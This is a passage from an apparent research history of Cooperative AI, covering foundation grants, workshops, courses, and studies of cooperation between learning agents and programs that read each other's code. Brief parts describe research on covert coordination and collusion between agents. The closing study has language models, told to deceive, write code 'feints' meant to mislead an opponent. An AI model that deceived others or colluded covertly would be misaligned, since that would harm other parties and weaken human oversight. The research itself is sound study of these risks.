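The foundation began with one grant for each line of research. In its *Announcements*, the foundation promised $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Conitzer was setting up at Carnegie Mellon University, and $200,000 for a researcher in Foerster's new laboratory at the University of Oxford. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) later listed the Oxford grant as £166,370.

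FOCAL aims to develop decision theory and game theory for advanced machine agents, so that they can cooperate and avoid catastrophic failures. In a December 2023 talk, Conitzer said the laboratory was especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". He compared them to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something they share, and gave the example of conference speakers who have five minutes each.

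Conitzer's proposed remedy is to use the ways machines differ from people. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, he writes that designers usually model AI agents on humans, and so overlook agents that are fundamentally unlike human strategists. Such agents might avoid these tragedies in new ways, but researchers studying them can no longer rely on many of their intuitions about game theory, decision theory and even how beliefs are formed. He considers existing work in philosophy and game theory a good place to start.

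Oesterheld's grounded FairBot shows why beliefs are a problem. Only the first run in its chain of simulations determines a player's real move, so a program that could think about its situation would have to estimate how likely it was to be in that run. A human player never faces this question, and standard game theory has no method for answering it. FOCAL's agenda therefore includes questions about copies and simulations that the 2020 agenda left out. Conitzer and Oesterheld set out the wider programme in a paper with the same title as Conitzer's talk.

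Foerster, who had led the work on LOLA, wanted to study agents that take one another's learning into account and may influence it. The Oxford grant paid for his group's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, who worked mostly on deep multi-agent reinforcement learning and human-AI interaction. The group also planned to combine multi-agent learning with agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, and to apply its methods to real problems.

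The foundation thus supported both lines from the start, but in separate laboratories with different aims. It does not mention training agents in its summary of FOCAL's grant, or decision theory in its summary of the Oxford grant.

According to the EA Forum, the funder also committed $3 million directly to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2021 to help establish FOCAL. The foundation's $500,000 was separate, since its announcement describes the funder's contribution as "another $3 million". FOCAL therefore had commitments of $3.5 million, more than seventeen times the amount first announced for the Oxford researcher.

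### Seventeen grants

The foundation described twelve grants on the list that it updated in December 2024 and five more in July 2025. The table sorts them by what the foundation wrote about each project:

- **Theory:** the summary mentions decision theory, or agents that read, copy or simulate one another.
- **Learning:** the summary mentions agents that learn while interacting with other agents, whether the researchers train such agents or only test them.
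- **Other:** the summary mentions neither.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Decision and game theory for machine agents | Theory |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | Machine learning among several agents | Learning |
| Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | Melting Pot contest | Learning |
| Khan, University College London | £10,000 | Opponent shaping in more complex games | Learning |
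| Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions | Other |
| Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | Spontaneous cooperation in large groups of learners | Learning |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | Learning when one agent commits first | Learning |
| Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | Combining the preferences of many people | Other |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering | Other |
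| Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Cooperation and negotiation by language models | Other |
| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative agents are | Learning |
| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | Norms that emerge among self-interested agents | Learning |
| Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to new partners | Learning |
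| Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite | Other |
| Hatz, Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | Measuring the ability to coerce | Other |
| Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | AI support for humanitarian negotiators | Learning |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | Interacting AI agents and international security | Other |

One grant went to theory (at FOCAL), nine to learning and seven to other work. The December 2024 list has nine grants in dollars, which total 2.72 million dollars. FOCAL received 18 per cent of this, learning 34 per cent and other work 48 per cent. If the two grants in dollars from the July 2025 list are included, FOCAL's share falls to 16 per cent and learning's rises to 41 per cent. The percentages leave out six grants in other currencies, three of which were for learning.

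Some of the classifications are debatable. Taylor's project involves reinforcement learning, but it is about what one model learns from its training, so it counts as other work. A rule that excluded research that also covers language models would remove the Michigan and Washington projects from the learning group.

The rule for counting grants as theory is also narrow, and it excludes two projects. Gerstgrasser and Parkes study Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond, as when a driver in Chicken visibly commits to going straight. The Harvard researchers wanted agents to find such commitments by learning. Halpern's project is on mechanisms that reward agents for signalling their intentions reliably. If both counted, theory's share of the dollar grants on the December 2024 list would be 28 per cent.

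The funder's direct support for FOCAL makes a much larger difference. Adding that 3 million dollars to the same list raises theory's share to 3.5 million out of 5.72 million dollars, or 61 per cent. The foundation's grants are therefore a poor guide to how much its main funder cared about decision theory. By paying for most of FOCAL itself, the funder may have left the foundation free to support other subjects. The 61 per cent doesn't mean that most research in the field is theoretical, because the funder may have supported other projects directly, and Google DeepMind pays for multi-agent learning from its own budget.

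A small number of theory grants could also mean that few theorists applied, or that reviewers rejected those who did. The foundation does not publish summaries of unsuccessful applications. In 2024 it received just over 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000. A shortage of money doesn't explain the low number of grants, because the foundation had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if it received enough good proposals.

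In its 2025 call, the foundation gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems that affect cooperation. It was less interested in theoretical analyses with very restrictive assumptions that were unlikely to apply to advanced AI. This could count against the theorems on Löbian cooperation, which assume a perfect exchange of source code. The foundation also gave low priority to settings in which all agents have the same objective, which would have counted against some training research.

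In other respects the foundation's criteria favour theory. The foundation tries to avoid paying for work that others would soon do anyway, and companies have more reason to train agents than to prove theorems about them. But a summary describes what researchers intended when they applied, so it can't show whether a project on learning later used a theorem about program equilibrium, or whether FOCAL ran experiments with trained agents.

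The count also leaves out four grants from 2025 that the foundation had not yet described in July of that year, everything it awarded later, and its support for students and other junior researchers. In 2024, the foundation spent £278,142 on PhD fellowships, 27 per cent of its grant spending that year. For 2026, it chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), one fellow plans to study the circuits that allow agents to coordinate covertly, and another is building a testbed in which decoy agents probe for collusion.

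The foundation supports other junior researchers through outside training programmes. Its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) gives the example of Aron Vallinder, who studied how norms of cooperation evolve in groups of language models, with Edward Hughes as his mentor. These examples are closer to experiments on trained systems than to decision theory, though a handful of projects can't show what a whole programme is like.

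### Two contests with DeepMind's tools

The foundation's money and DeepMind's software came together most directly in two public contests at NeurIPS. The foundation worked with Google DeepMind and MIT, where Dylan Hadfield-Menell received the grant, on the first contest in 2023. Participants entered agents in Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent environments, to which the organisers had added new content for the contest. The agents had to pursue their own goals while cooperating with unfamiliar partners. The scenarios tested whether they could coordinate, bargain, and enforce or commit to agreements. The 117 teams made 672 submissions and competed for a prize pool of $10,000.

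In its summary of Akbir Khan's small grant at University College London, the foundation mentions related but independent work that produced versions of Melting Pot scenarios needing less computing power. These versions let more researchers work on the problems DeepMind chose, whether or not they enter a contest.

A year later, the foundation organised a contest for agents based on language models. It used Concordia, a Google DeepMind framework in which language models create open-ended worlds in text, similar to tabletop role-playing games. Participants in Melting Pot train agents to act in simple video games, whereas an agent in Concordia deals with others in words. The Concordia Contest had 197 participants and 878 submissions, and 15 did better than the best baseline agent.

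The foundation's main aim for the Concordia Contest was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, and its second was to design better agents. The number of participants is reasonable evidence of interest, but weak evidence that the winning agents would cooperate well outside the contest or that the participants kept working on the subject.

Both contests extended the line of research that trains agents. In the foundation's descriptions, agents have to cope with partners they don't know, and no event lets them read a partner's code. The foundation could have organised such an event, since open-source game theorists had already held their own tournaments.

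### The 2026 call for proposals

In June 2026, Google DeepMind also became a partner in the foundation's grantmaking. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to 10 million dollars for research on the risks that arise when large numbers of AI agents deployed by different people and companies interact. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA is a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm also supported the call. Researchers could apply for up to 300,000 dollars or, in a higher tier, up to a million. The partners planned to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

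The call has four priority areas. Researchers can build realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, or study how large networks of agents behave and fail. They can also develop ways to monitor agents after deployment, or test the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment. None of the descriptions mentions decision theory.

Open-source game theorists would probably find the most opportunities in the work on commitment. They could propose a protocol that lets one company's agent verify how another's will act, as FairBot does by finding a proof about its opponent. Applicants to the call are asked to stress-test such protocols, so proving that two programs cooperate would be only part of the work.

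## What the workshops, seminars, summer schools and curriculum teach

The people behind Cooperative AI have chosen what to teach in two workshops, 22 seminars, four summer schools and two versions of an online course. Training agents is a regular topic in the workshops, the seminars and both versions of the course. Decision theory and programs that read each other come up far less often, and mostly through Conitzer, Clifton or people who had spent time at their organisations.

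### The NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021

Nine people organised the first workshop, held online on 12 December 2020. They included Dafoe, Graepel and Larson, who co-wrote the agenda, three future trustees of the foundation (Amodei, Hadfield and Horvitz), and Conitzer, the organiser closest to open-source game theory. Their programme, *Workshop* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), invites papers on ten topics, including "resolving commitment problems".

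The five invited speakers came from computer science, law and political science. Peter Stone spoke about agents that join a team without planning together first, Hadfield about norms, and Fearon about the difference between playing a game and designing one. Sarit Kraus discussed agents that learn to work with people, and William Isaac of DeepMind fairness. No talk was about proofs or source code, although one panellist, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, uses formal logic to study multi-agent systems.

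Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown took over as organisers for the second workshop, on 14 December 2021. They worked at DeepMind, Google Brain, Oxford and Facebook's AI laboratory, according to the call for papers (NeurIPS, 2021). They again invited papers on commitment problems, but gave half of the workshop's focus to coordination between agents that already have a reason to cooperate, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021). This included zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with a partner it never met in training. The organisers considered this focus a stepping stone towards the full problem. The focus also moved attention to situations in which nobody gains by defecting, so nobody needs a conditional commitment.

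The table counts the titles of papers and talks at the two workshops and the titles of the foundation's later seminars. A title counts as learning if it mentions learning, training or rewards, and as theory if it mentions source code, program equilibrium, commitment or decision theory.

| Programme | Titles | Learning | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2020 workshop | 24 | 11 | 0 |
| Papers, 2021 workshop | 35 | 16 | 0 |
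| Invited talks, both workshops | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Seminars, 2022 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Seminars, 2025–2026 | 15 | 2 | 1 |

The rule relies on titles, so it misses work on both sides. At least three more papers from 2021 are about training methods, which brings the total for the two workshops to 30 papers out of 59. Two of the 2022 seminars are at least partly about theory, although their titles use none of the listed words. More traditional game theory was well represented, for example by papers on computing correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends a move to each player. The zeros for workshop papers are still striking because the organisers had asked for work on commitment in both years. Without a list of rejected papers, we cannot tell whether theorists did not submit papers or reviewers rejected them.

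Some open-source game theorists were in contact with the new field from its first event, but they brought their other research to it. The list of 2020 papers kept by the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) includes work by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who later wrote the paper on DUPOC and CUPOD together. Critch had two papers on the list, one on assisting several people at once and one on inferring what people want when they act irrationally.

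The papers accepted in 2021 included *Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI*, about agents that differ over what counts as a fair agreement. Dafoe and Clifton were among its six authors, the clearest sign in either programme that the two groups had begun to work together. The paper is about bargaining, though, and its title doesn't mention program equilibrium.

### Seminars

In January 2022 the Cooperative AI Foundation began a fortnightly series of talks, "New Directions in Cooperative AI", which it wanted to be "explicitly agenda-setting" (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2022). Each speaker had to describe a line of work that many researchers could pursue and the foundation could support. The foundation paid $5,000 to anyone whose proposal it accepted.

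Conitzer spoke first, on why AI agents may cooperate better if they don't resemble people. Joel Leibo followed in February with a talk on how to measure and train the social abilities behind cooperation. Like the foundation's first two grants, the first two talks in its series were split between the two lines of research.

Clifton, by then a research analyst at the foundation as well as a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave the March talk with Sammy Martin, a doctoral student in London. They argued that skills which help an agent do well among other agents can make everyone worse off. An agent that understands others can deceive them more easily, and one that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. Clifton and Martin wanted the foundation to concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare, which they called "differential progress on cooperative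 intelligence", and presented early work on how to define and measure it. Their argument later shaped how the foundation taught commitment.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists no seminars between May 2022 and June 2025. Since then the subjects have broadened to include societies of language models, public deliberation, reputation, collusion and governance, and most talks belong to neither source-code game theory nor multi-agent reinforcement learning. The only talk from the game theory side was on 26 March 2026, when Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, spoke about safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement changes how delegates play a game and leaves everyone they represent at least as well off. According to the foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg had been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a visiting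 scholar at FOCAL, Conitzer's laboratory.

His talk opened a series for the foundation's PhD fellows. The next fellow to speak, in June, was Niklas Lauffer, who had just finished his doctorate at Berkeley and was about to join Google DeepMind. According to NataliaFA (2026), a foundation employee, Lauffer spoke about adversarial training, in which one agent learns to expose another's weaknesses. In a cooperative game, the adversary can make the other agent fail by sabotaging the shared task, but this also hurts the adversary and reveals little. Lauffer's method requires the adversary to stay rational, so that the failures it finds are ones a sensible partner could cause. In May, Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town had presented Molten Pot, a benchmark built from five Melting Pot environments and about a terabyte of recorded play. It tests agents that must learn from the recordings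 alone.

The two fellows show that the foundation still supports young researchers in each line, and that careers in the two lines can be quite separate. Sauerberg trained at the centres of the theoretical work, while Lauffer went to the company that dominates the experimental work.

### Summer schools

The summer schools began in 2023. Conitzer, one of the founders of the theoretical programme, lectured that year on "Foundations of Cooperative AI", which is also the title of his agenda with Oesterheld. At the 2024 school, Lewis Hammond of the foundation gave a talk on how to choose research that matters, and the foundation now requires its online students to watch it.

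The Cooperative AI Foundation's *8 Prioritisation* describes the summer school as mainly for PhD students, with some undergraduates and early-career researchers. The 2024 school was for people new to the area, but by 2026 the foundation was advertising an advanced programme for people already working in the field or studying it. It ran in Canada from 3 to 7 August, with talks by researchers and group projects. This change left the online course as the foundation's main introduction for beginners, so its content matters more than it did in 2024.

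### The first course

*Cooperative AI Course* (2024), a September directory entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, lists eight sessions, the first three of which are optional background. The foundation wrote the course, and BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, hosted it on its AI Safety Fundamentals site. The foundation later updated the readings, which include the February 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

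The five main units have 23 core readings or recordings. These include "Foundations of Cooperative AI", in the opening unit (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*), and Clifton's agenda, in the unit on differential progress (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*). The unit on differential progress also has a core item with the same title as Clifton and Martin's seminar. A student who did all the core work would encounter both research programmes that treat decision theory as part of the subject.

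Training had a larger share of the curriculum. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, on the capabilities and dispositions agents need, three of the five core titles are explicitly about learning. They include papers on agents that learn to communicate and agents that learn by playing against themselves. *Unit 7* adds an agent that learns social norms by watching which behaviour others punish, and *Unit 8* a system that learns tax policy.

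The game theory in BlueDot Impact's optional *Unit 1* covers Nash equilibrium, the Prisoner's Dilemma and evolutionary games. Within the unit, four introductions to bargaining are themselves optional, although bargaining was central to Clifton's work. None of the unit's titles is about program equilibrium or Newcomb's problem.

### The current course

The Cooperative AI Foundation now runs its own eight-week course, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, most recently from 6 July to 28 August 2026. Students spend about five hours a week on it, including a 90-minute discussion. The foundation expects little prior knowledge, and past participants include a freelance journalist and a software engineer. It has labelled each reading and exercise as required or optional, which makes its priorities easier to see than in the first version.

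| Material | First course | Current course |
|---|---|---|
| "Foundations of Cooperative AI" | Core | Absent from sections 2 to 8 |
| Clifton's agenda | Core | Excerpts required |
| The 2020 agenda | Absent from the main units | Part on institutions required, other capabilities optional |
| Paper on normative disagreement | Optional | Excerpts required |
| Paper on formal contracts | Optional | Introduction required |
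| Opponent shaping | No item of its own | Worked example and one required exercise |
| Program equilibrium | No item of its own | Absent from sections 2 to 8 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *1 What is Cooperative AI?* lists the aims of the opening section. Students should be able to explain why alignment may not be enough when there are many agents, how classic game theory applies to AI systems, and what questions research on language models might address. None of these aims covers decision theory.

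In *4 Cooperative Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation also explains why it made most of the 2020 agenda's chapter on capabilities optional. It warns students that the paper is technical and "spends most of its time listing citations over explaining concepts". The warning is fair, but making the reading optional lets students skip the agenda's discussion of conditional commitment, while they still have to read its discussion of institutions.

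The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2 Mixed Motive Settings* acknowledges that no law of nature makes AI agents behave like the self-interested people of game theory, which is close to Conitzer's starting point. Unlike Conitzer, it uses the point only to raise the objection that developers could simply build friendly agents. It answers that developers have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. The next unit, *3 Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, teaches a complex-systems approach, which the foundation recommends for very large numbers of low-stakes interactions. This unit has 3 hours and 45 minutes of required work, compared with 2 hours for mixed-motive games.

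### Opponent shaping and the missing regress

Students encounter the training line of research most directly in the section on cooperative agents. They play an online game about repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which strategies compete and the successful ones spread, and read the opening of the paper on inequity aversion. They must then explain why companies would avoid giving their agents this aversion unless other companies did the same. The foundation explains opponent shaping with the Bach or Stravinsky example described earlier.

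The required exercise on shaping takes half an hour. Agent A chooses its best response to agent B's learning algorithm, but B is doing the same to A, so A must model B modelling A, and so on. Students have to understand this regress and consider when deeper reasoning is worth the effort. In an optional exercise, they predict how two ordinary learners will behave in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then how the two will behave if each takes one step of the other's learning into account. This is close to the comparison that Foerster and colleagues made with LOLA.

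Programs that simulate each other face a very similar regress. FairBot avoids it by relying on proof, and Oesterheld's program avoids it by occasionally cooperating unconditionally. Neither solution settles how deeply a learner should model another learner, but a student who has just struggled with the exercise would be well prepared to understand both. This is probably the most natural place in the course to connect the two lines of research, but the foundation doesn't do so.

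A similar opportunity comes up in a required exercise in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *5 Cooperative Infrastructure*. There, the foundation treats it as well established that defection is the rational choice in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Students then imagine that both prisoners belong to a criminal community with a strong norm against confessing, and write a payoff table that takes the community's reaction into account.

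Most game theorists would accept the premise for the standard game, but it fails for programs like FairBot, and evidential decision theorists reject it for exact copies. A student who knows only the required material would conclude that cooperation requires repeating the game, changing the payoffs or adding an outside enforcer.

The rest of the infrastructure section has the same emphasis. Students read about a mediator that can act for trained agents if they let it, formal contracts between agents, rules that adapt as agents learn, and identity systems for AI agents. The foundation points out that opponent shaping, mechanism design (setting the rules of a game to get good results) and norm enforcement all influence what agents learn. The influence comes from one agent in opponent shaping, from whoever controls the environment in mechanism design, and from a whole group in norm enforcement.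 The foundation could have added a program's readable code, which changes what is worth doing for everyone who reads it.

### Commitment as a danger

The Cooperative AI Foundation's course has about 27 hours of required work. Most of the work on commitment is in *7 Back-fire Risks*, where it takes 45 minutes. Students spend 10 minutes on what makes a commitment credible and whether advanced AI agents will find credible commitments easier to make than people do. They spend 15 minutes on excerpts from Clifton's agenda, including the part on commitment and transparency, which is the required reading closest to open-source game theory. The other 20 minutes are on "commitment races", in which each side hurries to commit before it learns what the other will do.

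The foundation teaches commitment here because an agent can also use it to make threats, as Clifton and Martin argued in 2022. It extends this concern to nearly every ability that gives one agent influence over another, including punishment and opponent shaping, and considers a misaligned system much more dangerous if it has such abilities. It therefore advises researchers to consult colleagues who care about safety before they pursue or publish risky work. It also warns that cooperation can be harmful, as when agents collude, and that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion.

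These are good reasons to teach the risks of commitment, but they apply equally to opponent shaping, which students first meet as a promising tool and only later as a danger. For commitment, the infrastructure section presents outside enforcement as a solution, while binding commitments by the agents themselves appear mainly as a hazard. Students would learn why an agent that can bind itself might start a race, but the foundation doesn't discuss FairBot's conditional commitment alongside that danger.

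Difficulty is a more likely reason for leaving out the theorems, but it doesn't explain every omission. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *How to Engage with the Curriculum* explains that most required material has no prerequisites and most optional material does. Löb's theorem would be hard for a freelance journalist, but Howard's self-recognising program only compares two texts, and anyone who can follow the Bach or Stravinsky example could understand it in ten minutes. Difficulty also doesn't explain why the harder results are missing from the optional material, which includes whole research papers on training.

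The background reading has the same gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Appendix* covers standard solution concepts, games that unfold over time, several reinforcement learning methods and the basics of language models. It recommends a textbook chapter on repeated games but leaves out the part on games played by automata (very simple machines). Textbooks usually use automata to introduce the idea that a player can be a program, though automata don't read each other's code.

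Students don't learn multi-agent reinforcement learning in depth either. The required readings on trained agents take at least an hour and a half, but they are mostly abstracts and introductions. The account of how researchers implement opponent shaping is optional, as are the technical parts of the papers on inequity aversion and mediators. A student who finishes the required work could explain what shaping is and why two independent learners might defect, but couldn't write down LOLA's update or train a pair of agents. They could also define a credible commitment and describe a commitment race, but might never have heard of program equilibrium, superrationality or functional decision theory.

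In the final section, students spend an hour on the foundation's 2025 call for proposals and argue that one more of its research areas should be high priority. They could choose theory, but they would have to find the best arguments for it outside the course.

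## Whether trained agents can reach the cooperation that the theory describes

FairBot cooperates with its copy because a programmer gave it a rule for doing so. Gradient learners in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma start without such a rule and learn to defect. Open-source game theorists design agents that use transparency or similarity to cooperate, while researchers who train agents want to know whether learning can produce the same behaviour.

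The cap-trading payoffs show what an agent would have to learn. A player who cooperates with probability *p* gets −0.5*p* + 1.5*q*, where *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates. Suppose that *q* rises by *k* for each unit by which *p* rises. Each unit of *p* then lowers the player's payoff by 0.5 directly and raises it by 1.5*k* through *q*, so cooperating increases the payoff when *k* is more than one third. This condition does not appear in any of the papers discussed below, but it is a convenient way to compare their results.

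An opponent that reads code can create this dependence. When *e* is 0.1, *k* is 0.9 for anyone who plays against Oesterheld's grounded FairBot. A learner faces the same condition when another agent shapes it. *k* is then how much more often the shaper cooperates after the learner cooperates than after the learner defects.

Resemblance between agents is another possible source. If two agents make the same choice with probability *r*, the second cooperates with probability *r* when the first cooperates and with probability 1 − *r* when the first defects. The difference between these probabilities, 2*r* − 1, is more than one third when *r* is above two thirds, and evidential decision theorists recommend cooperation above that threshold.

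Causal decision theorists accept code reading and shaping as reasons to cooperate, because in both cases one agent's behaviour changes what the other does. They reject resemblance as a reason because, although two agents with the same training may usually make the same move, neither move affects the other, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. On the causal view, *k* is therefore zero and defection scores half a point more.

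### A similarity score in place of source code

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) found a way for agents to cooperate based on their resemblance to each other, using reasoning that a causal decision theorist could accept. They presented the paper at NeurIPS in 2023. Their co-authors, Roger Grosse, Vincent Conitzer and Jakob Foerster, included the heads of the two laboratories that received the Cooperative AI Foundation's first grants.

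The researchers give three reasons for not relying on full transparency. Agents rarely have it in practice. It also allows many equilibria, some of them worse for the players than those of the original game. Finally, for two neural networks to read each other, at least one needs an input at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

Oesterheld and colleagues instead let each agent see a single number that measures how different the two agents are. Two principals each submit a policy, which receives the number before choosing a move. A mediator could supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base. When a principal changes its policy, this changes the number that the other policy receives and may change that policy's move. Similarity therefore has an ordinary causal effect, which the principals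 can use without taking a side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

In the simplest case, a policy cooperates if the number is at or below some threshold and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The payoffs in the main example are those of the cap-trading game, doubled and then increased by one point.

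If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, and its own policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The other policy cooperates 90 per cent of the time. With the cap-trading payoffs, the principal that lowered its threshold gets −0.4 + 1.35 = 0.95 instead of 1. The other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as that of the principal's own policy, so *k* is one half, which is above one third.

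The two principals could also get stuck at a worse outcome. If both thresholds are 0.5, both policies cooperate half the time, and neither principal gains by changing its threshold alone. Raising it would widen the gap and make the other policy cooperate less. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a difference score can support every outcome that full transparency can, which means any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to. The proof uses a score that is 0 if the other principal submitted the expected policy and 1 otherwise. This score works like CliqueBot's comparison of texts, so the theorem depends heavily on the freedom to choose how to measure difference. With a suitable measure, one player can cooperate all the time in equilibrium while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

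More natural measures rule out such lopsided results. The researchers require that copies receive the lowest scores, that the measure treat both players alike, and that a player learn little about the other policy from a high score. In symmetric games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in cap trading, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff. This is because a player who got less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

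### Training networks to use the score

The theorems prove that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that learning agents can find them. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could do so in a single-round game where cooperating is itself hard to learn. They had to invent the game because the complex dilemmas that researchers usually train agents in also allow cooperation by other means, such as repetition.

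Each player's move in the new game is a function, a rule that turns any list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. One fixed function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and a player's payoff depends on how close both players' functions are to each of these. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5, so it is worthwhile once *k* is above one fifth, an easier condition to meet than in the cap-trading game.

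The difference score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. The networks took turns learning, each using gradient steps to do better against the other's current version.

Networks that began with random settings generally ended in mutual defection. Their average payoff over 26 runs was −5.26, slightly worse than defecting perfectly. The researchers attribute this to a bootstrapping problem. A rule of cooperating with similar policies and defecting against the rest is the best reply to a policy that follows the same rule, but the best reply to a policy that doesn't is to defect. Training therefore doesn't push a network towards the rule until its opponent has adopted it, and the network is unlikely to find the rule by chance.

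The researchers therefore added a pretraining stage called "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". Before the two networks played each other, each learned to do well both against an exact copy of itself and against networks with random settings. All 28 runs with pairs of networks produced the intended pattern, in which a network cooperates when the score is low and moves towards defection as the score rises.

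When the pretrained networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, or 56 per cent of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

Pretraining is a form of design, since the researchers chose training partners that would lead to a particular rule. But they did not write the rule itself, and the networks kept part of it when each was free to become more selfish. The networks cooperated almost fully with each other right after pretraining, then quickly unlearned some of this cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that distinguishing copies from random networks is poor practice for distinguishing a cooperative opponent from a skilled selfish one. A network trained this way could cooperate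 with opponents that are too different from it, which would leave them little reason to cooperate.

LOLA could also find similarity-based cooperation in this game, though less reliably than pretraining did. Results were similar for programs that read each other. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, Hutter (2020) gave learners programs with the structure of the grounded FairBot and left only a few parameters for them to set. Learners that looked for the best reply failed to reach the cooperative equilibrium, while LOLA and its more stable successor converged to mutual cooperation. In both settings, some learning methods reached the cooperative equilibrium, but plain self-interested learning from an arbitrary start did not.

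### Partners trained separately

Zero-shot coordination, or working with a partner from a separate training run, can fail even when the agents' interests agree completely. Earlier work assumed that the agents' developers could agree on a learning algorithm but not on names for the actions and observations, so they couldn't, for example, agree in advance to pull "the left lever". That work proposed other-play, which trains an agent to do well with a partner for which the interchangeable parts of the game have been relabelled at random. This discourages conventions that depend on arbitrary names.

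In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis, Oesterheld and Foerster turned this informal problem into a precisely defined game between the developers. All four have also studied agents that read or resemble each other. Michael Dennis worked with Critch on DUPOC and CUPOD, and the other three helped write the paper on similarity scores.

They show that other-play is not an optimal solution, because several policies can do equally well by its standard and still fail with one another. For example, two players each pull one of two identical levers, twice, and score whenever they pull the same one. If they match the first time, both could stay with that lever or both could switch, and either convention guarantees another match. Neither convention depends on the levers' names. But an agent trained to stay will always fail to match an agent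 trained to switch on the second pull.

Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking step that makes separate training runs settle on the same policy, and proved that the new method is both optimal and an equilibrium of the developers' game. But research on zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem does not capture this aim and suggested another way to describe it.

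Decision theorists ask a closely related question: what should an agent do if it knows that the other party reasons by the same method? The lever game complicates the superrational answer, because two developers can use the same algorithm and still get different results. Chance events in training determine which of the equally good policies each agent learns. Asking what a shared algorithm guarantees exposed a flaw in one training method and led to a new method. The lever game is easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma in one respect, because neither developer gains by defecting.

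### Language models that write programs

A language model is a trained network that can write readable code, so it can connect the two lines of research. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington studied such models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. The Cooperative AI Foundation was one of their funders.

They first tested whether models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 per cent of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84 per cent after they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

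These scores are good evidence that models can follow the logic of a strategy, but weaker evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs respond only to an opponent's past moves. FairBot is harder to predict because its move depends on what it can prove about another program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs of its own. In each of ten stages, two agents submitted Python programs that played a ten-round game, either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. Each program received the other's source code as input, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

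Deceptive agents wrote the most programs that tried to exploit the opponent, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead its reader. Even so, they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The other two types outscored honest agents, but not by much.

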